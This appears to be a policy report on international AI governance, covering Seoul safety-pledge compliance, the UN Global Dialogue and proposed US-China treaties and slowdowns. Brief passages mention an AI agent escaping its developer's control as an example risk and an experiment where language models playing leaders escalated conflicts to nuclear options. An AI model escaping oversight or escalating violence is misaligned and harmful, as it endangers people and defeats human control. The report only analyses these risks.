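The pledge still spread, and four more companies had joined by February 2025. In China, DeepSeek and sixteen other firms signed a domestic set of safety commitments in December 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the wording of these commitments strikingly similar to the Seoul text. Companies also made new promises in New Delhi, but these were to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages.

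### Who kept the promise

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked compliance instead and published its Seoul Commitment Tracker just after the deadline. According to the ITU report, the tracker found that six firms had fully complied, four had partly complied and six had fallen short. Meta, xAI and Mistral were among the ten that had not fully complied.

A company could comply fully with the Seoul pledge and still leave outsiders unable to tell at what level of risk it would stop. The Midas Project also graded the quality of the policies, and the highest grade was a B-minus, for Anthropic's. It complained that even firms that had published everything they promised described their thresholds vaguely.

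Later in 2025, eight of the signatories, by then twenty in number, had still not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Two of the eight, IBM and Samsung, had published related documents that did not amount to a framework for severe risks, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, which evaluates AI models.

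*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve existing frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would accept. In many frameworks, companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing but did not specify who would decide.

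These scores should be read with caution because most of the researchers work for SaferAI, which promotes this kind of risk management, and because they judged what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what companies do. The researchers also accept that a young industry will score badly against one with decades of practice. But a company that copied the best existing answer on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median, so inexperience does not explain all the shortfall.

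The frameworks have also acquired some legal weight. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework, and California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating the framework it published, although Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. The voluntary promise therefore helped lead to a legal duty, which is more than most summit texts achieve. However, the fine puts companies that write precise frameworks at a disadvantage, because their violations are easier to detect.

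A newer assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), shows little improvement. In the July 2026 index, which covers nine companies, seven outside reviewers gave Anthropic a C-plus, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The Seoul pledge is only one of the index's 37 indicators, so the index does not update the Seoul tracker's count. However, it shows that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework almost sixteen months after the deadline.

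Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns against the race to build superintelligence and that several of its reviewers share its fears. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let anyone download their models, since their customers can add their own safety controls. The complaint may be fair for some of the grades, but a company can publish its thresholds whether or not it releases its models.

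### Stopping only if the others stop

In the most important Seoul promise, companies agreed to stop if they could not make a model safe. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

The companies make a serious argument that a developer that stops alone loses customers and researchers to rivals who may be less careful, and that the dangerous model gets built anyway. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option of a pause or slowdown, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support one. But they would act only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. The companies have not settled what would trigger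 the pause, what would end it or who would make those judgments.

If every company promises to stop only when the others do, none of them has to stop until somebody negotiates an agreement. Stelling and colleagues see a related danger in frameworks that measure risk against competitors' models. Each company can lower its standards a little because another has done so, until standards have fallen at all of them.

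It is unclear whether this breaks the Seoul commitment. The text makes no exception for competition. But the clause that lets companies change their approach refers to all eight promises, including the one to stop, so a company could argue that it only has to explain itself publicly. Governments that wanted a firm promise to stop should have excluded it from that clause.

### Geneva and the proposal for two strands

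Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva. Swiss officials said they were aiming for the second quarter of 2027 and that Japan and the United Arab Emirates had expressed interest in hosting later summits, according to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, plans to track past commitments before then (*Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*). The Geneva summit will have more competition than its predecessors. The UN has a new dialogue on AI, and 29 countries have signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization proposed by China, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. France also brought the heads of AI companies to a working lunch with G7 leaders in June 2026, so the summits are no longer the only place where they meet.

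*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, July 2026) argued that the series had grown too large and informal to do sustained work on advanced AI. The paper renewed a proposal that Velasco and others first made just before the Paris summit. Participating countries would give the series an explicit mandate and split it into two strands. A core group of governments would negotiate on the most capable systems, with the leading companies taking part, perhaps as observers. Many more countries would join an open strand on using AI in the public interest.

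The proposal calls these strands "Track 1" and "Track 2", but diplomats would call both Track 1 because governments would take part officially in each.

The original version goes into the most detail. The summit would rotate among regions, and core members would bid to host it and choose the host two years ahead. The past, present and next hosts would plan together (a "troika"). A small permanent team would keep records from one summit to the next, and technical meetings between the annual summits would review progress on earlier commitments. The Seoul pledge had no such arrangements, so a non-profit ended up grading it. The core group would set its own agenda, while the host would choose the topics for the open strand. A host could then add jobs or culture without pushing safety aside the way the Paris summit did.

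The main objection is that a small group would make decisions for everyone else. Velasco and colleagues suggested sixteen possible core members, including the EU, the United States, China and India, but none from Africa or Latin America, although Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all been at Bletchley. They chose membership criteria such as a country's AI capabilities and expert talent, and expected complaints about an exclusive club. They argue that poorer countries already have a voice in larger institutions, whereas no other forum deals specifically with the most capable systems. Some of the team work for Google DeepMind, which would have a place in the core strand.

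A smaller group would not necessarily be bolder either. China declined to sign in Seoul, where the ministers' group was still small, and the United States has since signed only a text that commits it to very little. Velasco and colleagues themselves thought that sustained political will mattered more than any particular design. A secretariat could record that the United States and China had failed to agree on a threshold, but it could not create the political will to set one.

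## The United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The United Nations opens its Global Dialogue on AI Governance to every member state, including those without an AI industry, and to companies, researchers and campaigners. At the AI summits, by contrast, host governments decide whom to invite. The Dialogue's first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Participants held discussions but did not negotiate, and the two chairs wrote a summary that no government has to accept. Governments could decide in late 2027 or 2028 to negotiate a firmer agreement.

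### From the Compact to the resolution

World leaders meeting in New York in September 2024 adopted the Pact for the Future, a non-binding programme for the UN, with an annex called the Global Digital Compact. In the annex, they agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. They also promised to look for voluntary ways to finance AI skills and equipment in developing countries, and to review the Compact during the General Assembly's 2027–28 session. Russia proposed a late amendment against interference in countries' domestic affairs. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it, and then adopted the Pact without a vote. Russia could have held up the whole text under the consensus rule used in the weapons talks.

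Costa Rica and Spain then led negotiations on how the panel and the Dialogue would work. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a June 2025 draft, mentioned the "non-military domain" only when describing the Compact. By 17 July, negotiators had revised it to limit all the activities of both bodies to that domain.

The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), allows participants to discuss international cooperation, compare experience and exchange views on subjects from the safety of AI systems to open-source software, but gives them no power to adopt rules. Sessions last at most two days a year and take place alongside another UN meeting, alternating between Geneva and New York. For each session, the President of the General Assembly appoints one co-chair from a developing country and one from a developed country. The co-chairs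 choose the main topics and write the summary.

The resolution contains no explanation of why delegates chose a summary over a negotiated text. The talks on autonomous weapons suggest that two days would be too short for 193 governments to negotiate one. Companies and campaigners also take part in the sessions, and governments seldom let them bargain over what states must do. Politics probably mattered more. A government that opposes global rules on AI can tolerate a forum that cannot make any, which may be why the United States let the resolution pass without a vote. The co-chairs control the summary's wording, as the chairmen did at the Law of the Sea conference, but they do not need anyone's agreement to it, and in return governments are free to ignore it.

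### Two days in Geneva

The first co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. They consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to Tanner and colleagues. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first.

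Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so about 30 member states did not. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* adds that the delegations included more than 60 ministers, and that over 1,000 organisations from outside government took part. The General Assembly had asked donors to help poorer countries with travel costs, but did not set aside money for this.

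The co-chairs grouped the subjects in the resolution into four themes:

- the opportunities and the social, economic and cultural effects of AI;
- the divide between countries that can develop AI and those that cannot;
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including whether different countries' rules can work together;
- human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight.

In January, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned against "two days of scripted national statements". The plenary sessions for governments were much like that. Most speakers had three minutes, heads of government and representatives of groups had five, and the microphone switched off at the limit. If all 163 delegations had spoken for three minutes, the statements would have taken more than eight hours. On the second day, the co-chairs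 ran out of time and apologised to the governments still waiting.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the most specific proposals. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, he asked for common minimum standards for the most advanced systems and common methods of testing them. He also proposed a child safety pledge, under which companies would test any system that children can use, prevent it from making sexual images of children, and make sure it connects a child in distress with a person who can help.

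### What governments wanted

| Speaker for | Main concern | Role for the UN |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Wider use of AI; voluntary cooperation with companies on security | None mentioned |
| China | An equal right to develop AI; open-source models; help for poorer countries | Main channel for governing AI |
| European Union | Rules that depend on the level of risk, based on evidence and human rights | A lasting forum, informed by the scientific panel |
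| Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries | Finance, skills and infrastructure | A platform that turns discussion into practical help |

The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who argued that companies know where AI is heading and governments do not, so only voluntary cooperation can keep up (transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*). The UN's scientific panel had started from the same imbalance but concluded nearly the opposite, that outsiders should have deeper access.

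China's industry minister promoted Chinese open-source models and invited delegates to a conference in Shanghai later that month. Zambia spoke for a group of countries, including China, that work together on capacity-building. Zambia urged states not to apply "unilateral economic measures" that violate international law. It named no country, but Chinese officials use similar language about American chip controls.

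Roberto Viola, a senior official of the European Commission, offered other countries the EU's experience of regulating AI but did not propose a treaty. The prime minister of Eswatini went further, saying that voluntary principles were not enough and asking for rules that outsiders can audit. Bahrain said it was preparing for a study of a global AI treaty. Indonesia's minister preferred "capacity before compliance", and Malawi's minister complained that poor countries had to choose between taking unacceptable risks and being left behind. Countries without an AI industry therefore all want help, but they disagree about how soon rules should be binding.

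### Speakers from outside government

On the first day the co-chairs opened the floor, and five people spoke for about three minutes each. Luisa Franco Machado, who runs a youth organisation, asked everyone aged 30 or under to stand and estimated that 10 or 15 people did. She objected that governments were regulating young people's use of technology when they should be regulating the power of technology companies. A speaker from the Children's Investment Fund Foundation asked who would own a health ministry's AI model, and who could still run it, after the grant that paid for it ended.

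A panel of experts followed. Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher, said that language models did well on 98 per cent of questions about widely accepted ethical principles. When his team asked each question in a hundred different ways, the figure fell to 58 per cent. If those results hold up, a company could honestly report that its model respects the principles even though the model often does not. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, wanted governments to refuse to buy AI systems that had not passed an independent evaluation, a step they could take without waiting for an international agreement.

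### What the co-chairs recorded

UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's technology office, lists the four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging:

1. AI can do a great deal for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as gaining access.
2. Closing the gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills will take sustained investment and cooperation.
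3. Developers and governments must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Most of the first two points are about capacity, in line with governments' ranking. Safety was part of one of the session's four themes and the first priority of most groups other than governments, but it has no point of its own. The list also contains no threshold, deadline or duty that anyone could check. This is partly because the co-chairs were looking for agreement among 163 delegations, and the American and European positions on regulation had little in common.

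According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups had asked for the summary to include red lines against biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that uses lethal force, and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse. None of these is among the four points. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, the groups still praised the co-chairs and called the session a welcome beginning.

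### From New York to the review of the Compact

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Mutryce Agatha Williams and Jihoon Cha, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, were appointed co-chairs in October. Unlike López and Tammsaar, they must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI, drawing on the earlier summaries and on contributions from others. This will be the first text in the process that needs governments' agreement. Even one sentence in it on testing advanced models would go further than the Geneva summary, which has none.

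The common understandings then go into the review of the Compact. Oweke, in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, expects the review between October 2027 and August 2028 and says governments could use it to renew the Dialogue as it is, let it produce a negotiated outcome, start separate talks on a legal instrument, or close the Dialogue down. The resolution calls for annual sessions but names locations only for the first two, and leaves the Dialogue's future to the review.

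The United States might not be able to prevent treaty talks, because the General Assembly can start them by a vote. In December 2019, despite American and European opposition, it voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to begin work on the cybercrime convention. The opponents joined the negotiations, and the Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote five years later. At that pace, AI talks that started in mid-2028 would finish in 2033.

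### Governments alone, or with everyone else

The Dialogue combines two procedures. The annual sessions are multistakeholder, while only governments will negotiate the common understandings and decide what follows the review.

| | Intergovernmental | Multistakeholder |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Governments, by consensus or vote | All participants, or nobody |
| Usual results | Treaties, resolutions | Technical standards, advice, shared vocabulary |
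| Reasons to comply | Law, pressure from other states | Usefulness, reputation |
| Common failure | Deadlock, or a text that important states reject | Well-funded participants dominate, and others ignore the result |

Governments argued over these procedures before, when they were deciding who should run the internet. At a UN summit in Tunis in 2005, some wanted to put the internet's address system under intergovernmental control, while the United States wanted an American non-profit to keep managing it. They compromised by creating the Internet Governance Forum, which is open to anyone and does not negotiate agreements. Engineers continued to set technical standards by rough consensus. In 2012, governments revised a telecommunications treaty in Dubai, but 55 of the 144 delegations entitled to sign it did not, many of them fearing that it would give states more control over the internet.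 The General Assembly made the Forum permanent in December 2025.

One panellist in Geneva concluded from this history that organisers should let everyone affected take part, use human rights law as a common standard, and set priorities by listening to the communities most at risk. The Netherlands and Switzerland also argued for including people outside government.

The precedent is less encouraging for safety limits. Companies have a strong reason to follow the internet's technical standards even though no law requires it, because equipment that doesn't meet them cannot connect to anyone else's. But a company that ignores a limit on dangerous AI capabilities can still sell its product, perhaps sooner than a more careful competitor. Multistakeholder talks can help design a good limit, but governments would probably have to enforce it, because they control most of the ways to penalize companies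 that ignore it, including fines, trade restrictions and the loss of public contracts.

### Legitimacy and the states without an AI industry

Oweke, who represented the Group of 77 in the UN's AI negotiations, argues from experience for universal membership. Many developing countries feel that they are still disadvantaged by tax and debt systems that richer countries designed and that have proved hard to correct. They want to help write the rules for AI before they come to depend on it. In Geneva, Costa Rica's minister said that Latin America and the Caribbean, with more than 660 million people, had attracted just 1 per cent of the world's investment in AI. Unlike a summit host, the UN has to invite these countries.

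Universal membership can also make rules harder to evade. Tshilidzi Marwala, the head of the United Nations University, warned of "AI governance arbitrage", in which developers take their data and computing to countries with weak rules. An agreement between the United States and China would not prevent this, because a third country could host what they had restricted. The third country is more likely to cooperate if it helped to write the rule and can afford to apply it.

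Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) acknowledges that the Dialogue cannot bind the United States or China. It describes making other countries' rules compatible as more promising, starting with shared definitions, comparable categories of risk and a common format for reporting incidents. A small company in Kenya could then test its product once and use the results in several countries. Compatible rules would do little, however, to restrain the developers of the most capable models, who can afford to comply with many sets of rules.

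### Slow talks without hard limits

The UN held the two-day discussion more than 21 months after the Compact. Two weeks later, experts met privately to assess it and the summer's other AI meetings. Tanner and colleagues report that several of them considered the outcome a partial success because governments of developing countries had a real chance to influence the direction of global rules. Others found the discussion abstract and the way forward unclear, partly because Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026. One thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing efforts.

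Some leaders of the safety discussion wanted common requirements as well as more dialogue. In a United Nations transcript from the second day, co-chair Rebecca Finlay, the head of Partnership on AI, singles out Guterres's call for common standards for advanced systems and common ways to verify them. Her fellow co-chair argued that principles could not create trust without evidence, safeguards and rules that work across borders. At the experts' meeting later that month, participants generally agreed that independent evaluators should assess systems alongside government safety institutes.

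Countries can pursue safety and capacity together. Indonesia's phrase "capacity before compliance" suggests a package deal like the one that brought China and India into the ozone treaty. Richer states would pay for skills, computing power and testing laboratories. In return, the recipients would apply common safety rules to the AI systems that companies sell or host on their territory. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI, which Pakistan and Zimbabwe supported in Geneva, but contributions would be voluntary. The deal would also require the leading developers' home countries to accept the same rules. In Geneva, the US delegation offered to share American technology with partner countries but did not offer to accept common rules.

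## Proposals to govern advanced AI through staged negotiation, and the alternatives

By December 2026, neither the AI summits nor the UN Dialogue nor the US-China talks had produced a binding limit on the most capable AI systems. Researchers, policy analysts and people who build those systems have proposed ways to reach one, but they disagree about whether to start with a US-China agreement, a reliable way to verify one, or domestic rules. Some think governments should not negotiate limits yet.

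### A treaty in six stages

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that fears superintelligence could wipe out humanity if companies build it with today's methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a full draft treaty to prevent that. In an appendix, they describe how governments might reach it in stages, but they call this a hypothetical scenario and "one possible pathway", and do not recommend it.

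| Stage | Who takes part | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States and China | Their leaders rule out some uses of AI and promise not to be the first to attack power grids, banks, hospitals or elections with it. Both start tracking chips. |
| 2 | United States and China; others may volunteer information | Senior officials get a secure channel. Each country sends the other a confidential yearly report on its most consequential systems and gives notice of very large training runs. |
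| 3 | United States and China lead; others join | Governments negotiate limits on training and research, and test ways to verify them. |
| 4 | As many countries as possible | The treaty takes effect. |
| 5 | Members | Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, and governments prepare for its effects on jobs and power. |
| 6 | Members | They build superintelligence under safeguards. |

Governments need not follow this order exactly. The US-China incident channel of September 2026 belongs to stage 2, although the two leaders have not announced the stage 1 promise on cyberattacks.

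Under the treaty, members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could train another model on that scale, though people could keep using existing ones. Members would also restrict research on better training methods, because these let developers build equally capable models with less computing.

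To check compliance, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level, while 100,000 would need less than three hours. Governments would look for hidden chips through sales records, satellite images, electricity use and interviews with people who build data centres.

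An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would amend the proposed AI treaty by consensus. A technical body could adjust definitions and thresholds more quickly, subject to the Council's veto. Other members could only recommend amendments, whereas a two-thirds majority can tighten the ozone treaty's limits for everyone. A small council can react faster, but either country could stop it from strengthening the AI treaty.

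Countries that refused to join and kept developing superintelligence would face export controls, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb those countries' data centres. A member could leave only after giving a year's notice and handing over or disabling its large chip clusters.

These threats might work against a middle-sized country, but they are hardly credible against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons. The plan therefore depends on both governments wanting the treaty, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist yet. The early stages would give officials practice and better tools, but would not by themselves give either government a reason to accept the limits in stage 4.

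### Technical exchange without a bargain

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings, 2026) proposes a much smaller effort, in which senior officials and technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test AI models and reduce their risks. They would start with cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They would not discuss export controls, Chinese access to American models, or pressure on China to give up open-source models.

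Neither government would make its actions depend on the other's. The Carnegie Endowment's Matt Sheehan calls this a "parallel" approach. There is no agreement to verify, and if one government withdraws, the other can keep using what it has learned. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a model. Each country already had its own reasons to keep people in control of launch decisions, so they had to negotiate only the time and place of the statement.

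Parallel action works when a country gains from a safety measure whatever its rival does. Suppose a country loses 2 units by running a test and gains 3 from the accidents the test prevents. It should run the test even if its rival doesn't. Now suppose a country that slows down loses 5 units of advantage, but gains 3 in safety from its own restraint and another 4 if its rival slows down too. If both slow down, each gains 2. A country that slows down alone loses 2, and one that races ahead while its rival slows down gains 4. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, and sharing information cannot solve that problem. The two countries would need a bargain and a way to catch cheating.

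MacCarthy and Schonander also report more ambitious proposals. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants an agreement that puts some constraints on both countries' AI. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggests a mechanism for managing crises, with red lines on matters such as cyber operations and biosecurity. MacCarthy and Schonander thought even Triolo's idea was too ambitious for the next phase of talks. About ten weeks later, the two governments agreed to the incident channel, which is part of what he suggested, but defined no red lines.

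### Experts before diplomats

Other proposals would have experts do more of the work before governments negotiate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) proposes that AI researchers and arms control specialists define dangerous military capabilities and develop ways to detect them. Diplomats could then negotiate limits that inspectors can check. In the meantime, governments could share information about their military AI to build confidence. Fujimoto and Benz work at a US national laboratory but write in a personal capacity.

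Fujimoto and Benz mention Pugwash as the kind of forum they have in mind, but they stress that nuclear inspectors had better instruments. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument can show how an AI model will behave in a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz cite an experiment in which five language models played national decision makers. All of them escalated the simulated conflicts to some degree, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. If two countries relied on such models, neither could prove to the other that its own would respect a treaty.

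Decades of talks have failed to give the treaty banning biological weapons a formal verification system, partly because so many companies and laboratories have the relevant skills and most of the research also has peaceful uses. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify. They suggest studying whether governments could limit only the computing power used for military systems, but nobody has yet shown that this would reduce the danger. If governments refuse to negotiate, Fujimoto and Benz recommend developing AI cautiously and continuing to talk, which would put little pressure on a country that wanted to go faster.

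In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposes that a leading AI research conference organise expert assessments modelled on those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. This would create a respected source of advice without waiting for governments to set one up. But Bommasani notes that climate reports often concentrate on expected outcomes with numerical estimates, because that is where scientists can agree. Some of the worst fears about AI concern events that may be unlikely and that nobody can reliably quantify, so a panel that looked for agreement in the same way might say least about them.

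Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) liked the idea of a central body that compares independently built models of AI risk, but worried about pressure on it. Governments with an interest in low estimates had put pressure on the climate panel, and AI developers would have similar reasons to play down the risks of their own systems. Excluding companies and governments would protect the body, but might also deprive it of the broad support that makes people listen.

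### Raising the level of talks with the risk

The Beijing-based World Internet Conference would put the UN in charge of AI governance. Yi Zeng, who later spoke at the UN Dialogue in Geneva, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led the work on its paper *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Contributors included staff of Alibaba, Tencent and several Chinese state research bodies.

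Its formula is "Scientific Assessment + Tiered Dialogue". With help from the UN's scientific panel, a new mechanism would identify risks and sort them by seriousness. Experts would handle routine problems, and professional organisations would join in when a risk concerned their field. Risks that could spread through whole societies would go to national representatives and, if necessary, heads of government. For example, engineers might deal with a fault in translation software on their own, while the escape of an AI agent from its developer's control could be referred to ministers within days.

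Later, the General Assembly could give a UN platform the power to set standards and oversee how countries apply those standards, and governments could accept firmer duties through conventions. Reviewers would publish regular assessments of each country's record, and companies would have to disclose information and undergo audits. In an emergency, countries could jointly suspend an experiment, stop a model's deployment or freeze funds. A government that broke the rules would mainly damage its reputation, a much weaker penalty than the sanctions and air strikes in the MIRI treaty.

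The tiers address a weakness in the US-China talks, where the people who understand an AI incident often lack the authority to act on it. But assigning a risk to a tier would be a political decision. The United States voted against the scientific panel's appointment and would probably object if UN experts classified an American company's accident as a global threat. The World Internet Conference also criticises export controls and rules made by "small cliques" of countries, so the plan is easier for Beijing to support than it is for Washington.

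### The employees' request

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that companies and countries under competitive pressure will not slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to coordinate a slowdown. Signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

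The request is short and leaves most of the design open. It does not name the negotiators, set a timetable, choose a method of verification or penalize countries that refuse to take part. Some signatories added conditions. Shengjia Zhao of Meta wrote that the effort would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

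Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, describe the steps this would require. Companies would first have to agree on what to slow down, perhaps model capabilities or the computing power they use for research. They would then need a way to check one another, perhaps through independent evaluators inside each company who could see its models, logs and internal messages. Finally, the US government would have to remove legal obstacles to cooperation, bind any company that refused to join, and extend the scheme to other countries. This is nearly the reverse of the MIRI plan, because American companies would agree among themselves before anyone negotiated with China.

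President Trump showed no interest in the idea, and China's foreign ministry called Amodei's warning "fearmongering". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Qi (2026) in the state-run Global Times (*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Chinese experts told the newspaper that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments to discuss pacing AI development at their September talks (*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*). Experts quoted in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) doubted that the leaders would agree to a slowdown, and the September announcements did not include one.

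The Chinese suspicion has some basis, since a deal that slowed both countries equally would preserve the American lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept permanent second place and that Washington must therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Threats might persuade China to negotiate, but they would also seem to confirm what the Global Times experts said about American motives. Leicht and Singer think Beijing may also change its mind if Chinese companies begin to see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

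### Starting at home

A government can also regulate its own companies without waiting for other governments. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the US government license several private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer could choose to follow one body's safety rules. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models could not sue the developer for damages. The private bodies would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would supervise them to keep them from competing by lowering their standards.

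Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly and is sceptical of controlling AI through chips, the approach on which the MIRI treaty depends. American export controls have given China more reason to build its own chip industry, and the controls will become less effective once China succeeds. Monitoring devices inside chips could also create new security holes. Ball cites Chinese hackers who got into American telephone networks partly through wiretapping systems that US law had required.

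The main weakness of Ball's plan is that it is voluntary. A company will join only if it expects lawsuits over misuse to cost more than certification, and the most reckless company may be the least worried about lawsuits. American certification also wouldn't restrain developers in other countries. Still, domestic rules can prepare the way for international ones, as national bans on CFC sprays did before the ozone treaty. Certifiers who learned to check American AI companies could later help check compliance with a treaty.

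### Whether talks can keep pace

The case against slow talks is that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen ways this could happen. Barnett works at MIRI and co-wrote its draft treaty, so the paper is not independent support for the treaty, but several of its arguments apply to any agreement that limits training.

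Limits on computing power go out of date quickly. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today, the level at which the MIRI ban starts, would take only 10²² in about four years at the slow rate, or about 14 months at the fast one. Governments took nine years to negotiate the Law of the Sea convention. Over a negotiation that long, even the slow rate would cut the requirement nearly 20,000-fold, and a single H100 could do the training in about 14 hours. Long-range forecasts like this are unreliable, but a limit based on computing power would need frequent revision.

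Other changes would be almost impossible to undo. Training an advanced model can take 10,000 chips or more, but running it takes only a few. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, so a copy can fit on an ordinary hard drive. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, there is no known way to prove to other countries that every copy has been deleted. Inspectors would then have to watch small computer clusters as well as large data centres.

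Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is. That uncertainty is a reason to act early, but it also makes the argument hard to test, because supporters can repeat it every year whatever happens. The steps Barnett recommends now are fairly cheap. Governments would track advanced chips, keep chip production limited to a few countries, require companies to report dangerous capabilities and incidents, and exchange information with rivals about large data centres.

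Ball also thinks that technical thresholds go out of date, and points out that several thresholds written before "reasoning" models appeared would not have covered those models. Ball therefore concludes that governments should regulate the companies that build advanced AI instead of distinguishing between models. This approach avoids constant revision, but it would not cover a new developer that caught up using cheaper methods.

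Official talks have sometimes moved quickly. Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel about four months after announcing a dialogue. Governments can therefore set up contacts and exchange information faster than they can write a treaty, so the early steps in most of these plans could keep up with the technology. Limits on training probably could not keep up unless experts draft a treaty and test verification methods before political leaders ask for them. This is the best reason to draft a treaty that no government supports yet.

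### Trust and verification

MacCarthy and Schonander think the two governments need to rebuild some minimal trust before they discuss red lines or restrictions on releasing models. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, argue that each country will assume the other is hiding chips, so the treaty must let both check for themselves. As Barnett notes, the strategic arms reduction (START) treaties support this view, because Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites even though they deeply distrusted each other.

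But the two positions are closer than they look. Barnett agrees that governments need some trust to accept inspections at all, and START inspectors also used methods that both sides trusted. For AI, by contrast, international proposals depend on tools that governments cannot yet rely on, such as meters inside chips and mathematical proof that a training run stayed within its limits, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Some of the AI governance research that Hatz reviewed draws on nuclear arms control for ways to manage without formal verification, such as shared norms, transparency and networks of experts. These are useful, but they give little protection against a government that intends to cheat.

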